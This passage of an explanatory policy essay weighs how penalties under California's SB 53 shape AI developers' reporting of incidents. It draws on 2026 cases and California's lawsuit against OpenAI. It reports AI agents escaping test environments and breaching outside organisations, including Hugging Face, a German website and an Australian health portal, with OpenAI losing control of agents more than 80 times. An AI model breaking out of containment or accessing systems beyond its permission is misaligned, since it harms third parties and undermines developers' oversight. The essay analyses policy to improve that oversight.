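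The law requires the auditor to be independent, but the developer hires the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before a reform made their auditors more honest. An AI auditor also needs scarce expertise and the developer's cooperation. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits too, but only from 2030, to give what the California State Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow.

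### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

| Incident | How it became known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | The victim detected and announced it, and OpenAI followed five days later |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organisations | Anthropic announced them in July, soon after OpenAI's announcement |
| OpenAI agents' takeover of a German website in May | Reuters reported it months later |
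| An incident at Google | The company confirmed it after a press report |
| OpenAI's loss of control of agents in tests, over 80 times | OpenAI told the Attorney General's office, which was investigating, according to the state |

KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack with OpenAI's testing. Hugging Face published an account on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the attackers on 21 July. By then a technically skilled victim was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI may have thought exposure very likely. In the example, if exposure is certain, silence costs $101 million and disclosure costs $100 million. A company in that position loses almost nothing by disclosing first and may gain some goodwill.

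Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days after OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's three breaches happened during evaluations dating back to April. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records, or Anthropic may have already known and found it easier to come forward once a competitor had taken most of the attention. An outsider cannot tell from the date of the announcement whether Anthropic was diligent or had stayed silent for several months.

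In the German and Google cases, journalists did some of the work that an inspector would do elsewhere. Victims can also be the last to learn of an incident. OpenAI delayed telling Australia that its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A duty to report to California would not necessarily help a foreign government in that position, because Californian officials need not pass the report on.

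These cases are poor evidence about penalties. The Hugging Face breach, the German takeover and the incidents at Anthropic and Meta all fell outside SB 53 as officials or reporters understood it, so those companies were not choosing between a report and a fine. Publicity, a search by the victim and competitors' announcements all came within a few weeks, which makes their effects hard to separate. The table omits any company that successfully hid its breaches, and a company with excellent monitoring might appear several times. Random inspections of test logs at several developers, before and after a change in the fines, would be better evidence.

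### California's lawsuit

California has tried to punish OpenAI without relying on SB 53's small fines. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued on 16 November. The title page of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

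The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, and that its public assurances about monitoring and secure testing were misleading. Bonta also wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the alleged practices. Those profits could be far more than $1 million, though a court would have to determine how much OpenAI earned from the practices.

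The state also accuses OpenAI of concealing information during the investigation. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Both sides made these claims at the start of the case.

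Other developers could draw opposite lessons from the suit. OpenAI publicly described the Hugging Face breach and then faced a lawsuit over it, which supports Arnold and Llerena's warning that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. But the state also alleges that OpenAI told investigators too little, so a cautious company might decide to answer a subpoena in full. The allegations of misleading assurances may also lead companies to say less publicly about their safety measures.

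Florida's Attorney General has asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. An order to stop work could cost OpenAI much more than any of the American fines. At least eight other states had sued the company by November, but over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users.

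### Larger fines

The simplest proposal is to scale fines to revenue, as the EU does. SB 53's maximum equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the law's $500 million threshold. For one with revenue of $20 billion it is 0.005 per cent, which the company earns in about 26 minutes. The European maximum of 3 per cent would be $600 million for the larger company, and silence in the original example would then cost

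0.3 × ($100 million + $600 million) = $210 million

The company would disclose. By the same calculation, the European maximum is large enough to make any company with revenue above about $7.8 billion disclose. But if the company in the example could spend $10 million to cut the chance of exposure to 10 per cent, the expected cost of silence would be $80 million and it would hide the incident. The calculation also assumes the maximum fine, which a regulator would probably keep for the worst cases.

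A company's revenue is a poor measure of how serious its violation was. Its revenue is the same whether it sends a form two days late or deletes the logs of an attack. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, but its $1 million ceiling leaves a court little room to penalize the deletion more heavily than the late form. With a higher ceiling, a court could impose a token penalty for the late form and a large one for the deleted logs.

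Another proposal is to punish concealing an incident more heavily than the incident itself. The American statutes already do this in a way, because they fine companies for failing to report an incident, not for the harm it causes. Adding a fine for the incident would make concealment more attractive unless the penalty for concealment also rose. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, every extra $1 million that a company pays for a reported incident requires about $2.3 million more in the additional penalty for hiding one. If the fine for a reported incident were $50 million, that additional penalty would have to be $350 million.

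A company facing such a penalty has more reason to hide that it knew. It could, for example, keep the word "incident" out of its e-mails, or let an engineer fix the problem without telling the lawyers. The penalty works better if a regulator can inspect test logs itself. Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators investigative powers partly for that reason, since the reports that SB 53 requires contain little more than a date and a short description.

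### Employees and outside evaluators

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of exposure without any inspector. Suppose 50 employees know about the hidden incident and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

Together with the original 30 per cent, this gives a 58 per cent chance of exposure. If the news then becomes public, the fine needed to make the company disclose falls from $233 million to about $73 million. The company can respond by telling fewer people, as cartels did when they kept secretaries out of their arrangements. If only ten employees know, the chance of exposure drops to 37 per cent and the necessary fine rises to about $173 million. But an AI company that hides an incident from its engineers will find the incident harder to fix.

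SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their own superiors. If an employee shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois will impose stronger internal reporting duties from January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

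California's special protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who notices strange traffic leaving a test environment might not qualify, though older Californian law protects other employees who report violations. Employees also have little to report if the conduct is lawful. For example, if someone at OpenAI had told the state in July that the company had not filed a report about Hugging Face, they would have been describing lawful conduct under the official reading of the law.

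Placing outside evaluators inside a company permanently would reduce the reliance on one employee's courage. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research access after the Hugging Face breach, and they uncovered much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour. But they could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that their report was good but said almost nothing about OpenAI's organisational failures.

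An embedded evaluator would be more useful if the law, rather than the company, set the terms. It would need to see logs that the company had not selected and report to someone other than the company. It might also have to be replaced periodically, because an evaluator that hopes to stay has a reason to please the company. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual outside audits. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the July breach, though he is not a neutral judge of his own bill.

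### Safe harbours and strict liability

A safe harbour protects a company from a penalty if it meets certain conditions. A safe harbour for testing might spare a developer that reports an incident promptly, just as American pilots avoid a penalty if they report a mistake within ten days. SB 53 has a narrow version, under which a model's deception does not count as an incident if it happened in a test designed to elicit it. Without this exception, researchers would have to report tests that worked as intended.

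A wider exemption is harder to defend after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that normally block risky cyber activity. If anything that happens in a test were exempt, the company would have had no legal reason to build a stronger enclosure. The exemption could instead cover only incidents that stay within the developer's own systems, or only developers that meet a containment standard. California's recommendations of 18 November 2026 include safety and security standards, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, and a legislature could make the exemption conditional on meeting them.

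Strict liability would make the developer pay for harm to others even if the harm happened in a careful test. Suppose a test has a 2 per cent chance of ending in an escape that does $50 million of damage to other companies, and the developer can cut that chance to 0.5 per cent by spending $600,000 on better containment. If the developer always has to pay for the damage, the containment saves it $750,000 on average, so it has a financial reason to build the containment without an official deciding in advance what good containment looks like.

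The result changes if victims cannot find out who attacked them. If they trace only half the attacks to a developer, containment saves the developer $375,000, and it does better to take the risk. This is a realistic worry, since Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had broken in. The chance of escaping liability also gives a developer a reason to make its agents' traffic hard to trace. Strict liability also does little about near misses. The July breach did limited financial damage, so liability for the harm might have been small relative to the importance of what the breach revealed about the agents. At the other extreme, a catastrophe could do more damage than any developer could pay for.

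### Heavy penalties and internal testing

Companies discover many incidents by testing their models. If every discovery leads to an expensive report, a company may test less. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20 per cent chance of causing an incident like the one in the reporting example, which also reveals a flaw. If the company releases the model without the test, the flaw has a 20 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs the company $500 million. The test therefore saves the company an average of $20 million in later accidents.

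| Reporting rule | What the company does about an incident | Expected cost of incidents in the test | Net value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine for silence | Hides it | $6.1 million | $8.9 million |
| Public report, with a fine large enough to compel it | Reports it | $20 million | −$5 million |
| Confidential report, with a $10 million fine for silence | Reports it | $6.4 million | $8.6 million |

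The heavy fine in the second row makes the company honest about incidents but also leads it to skip the test, so the flaw reaches the public. A regulator would see no hidden incidents and might think the policy had worked. Complying with the confidential rule costs the company only slightly more than hiding does, so it still runs the test, and the state learns about the flaw.

Arnold and Llerena argue that if a company must report the results of a risk assessment but no rule sets how thorough the assessment must be, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none. They propose minimum requirements, which would make skipping the test a violation too. Larger liability for accidents after release would also encourage testing. If an accident cost the company $1 billion, the test would save it $40 million, so it would run the test even under the rule in the second row. The objection to heavy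 penalties is therefore strongest when the law punishes a company for what it finds in a test but punishes it only lightly for what it failed to look for.

The case against light penalties is that a rich company can treat them as an ordinary expense. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A company with access to that much money will not change its plans over a $1 million penalty. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

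An AI company probably fears its customers, its investors and an order to stop work much more than the statutory penalty. Defenders of light fines can point to this, but the same fears also give the company a reason to stay silent, and a $1 million fine does almost nothing to offset them. Light fines make more sense for honest mistakes in paperwork, where a company gains little by staying silent.

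OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since called for a stronger SB 53. It may want one predictable rule instead of lawsuits, or want its competitors to face the same duties. The size of the fine would affect OpenAI's behavior less than whether a new law required it to report a breach like July's, who could read the report, and whether anyone outside the company could check that the list of incidents was complete.
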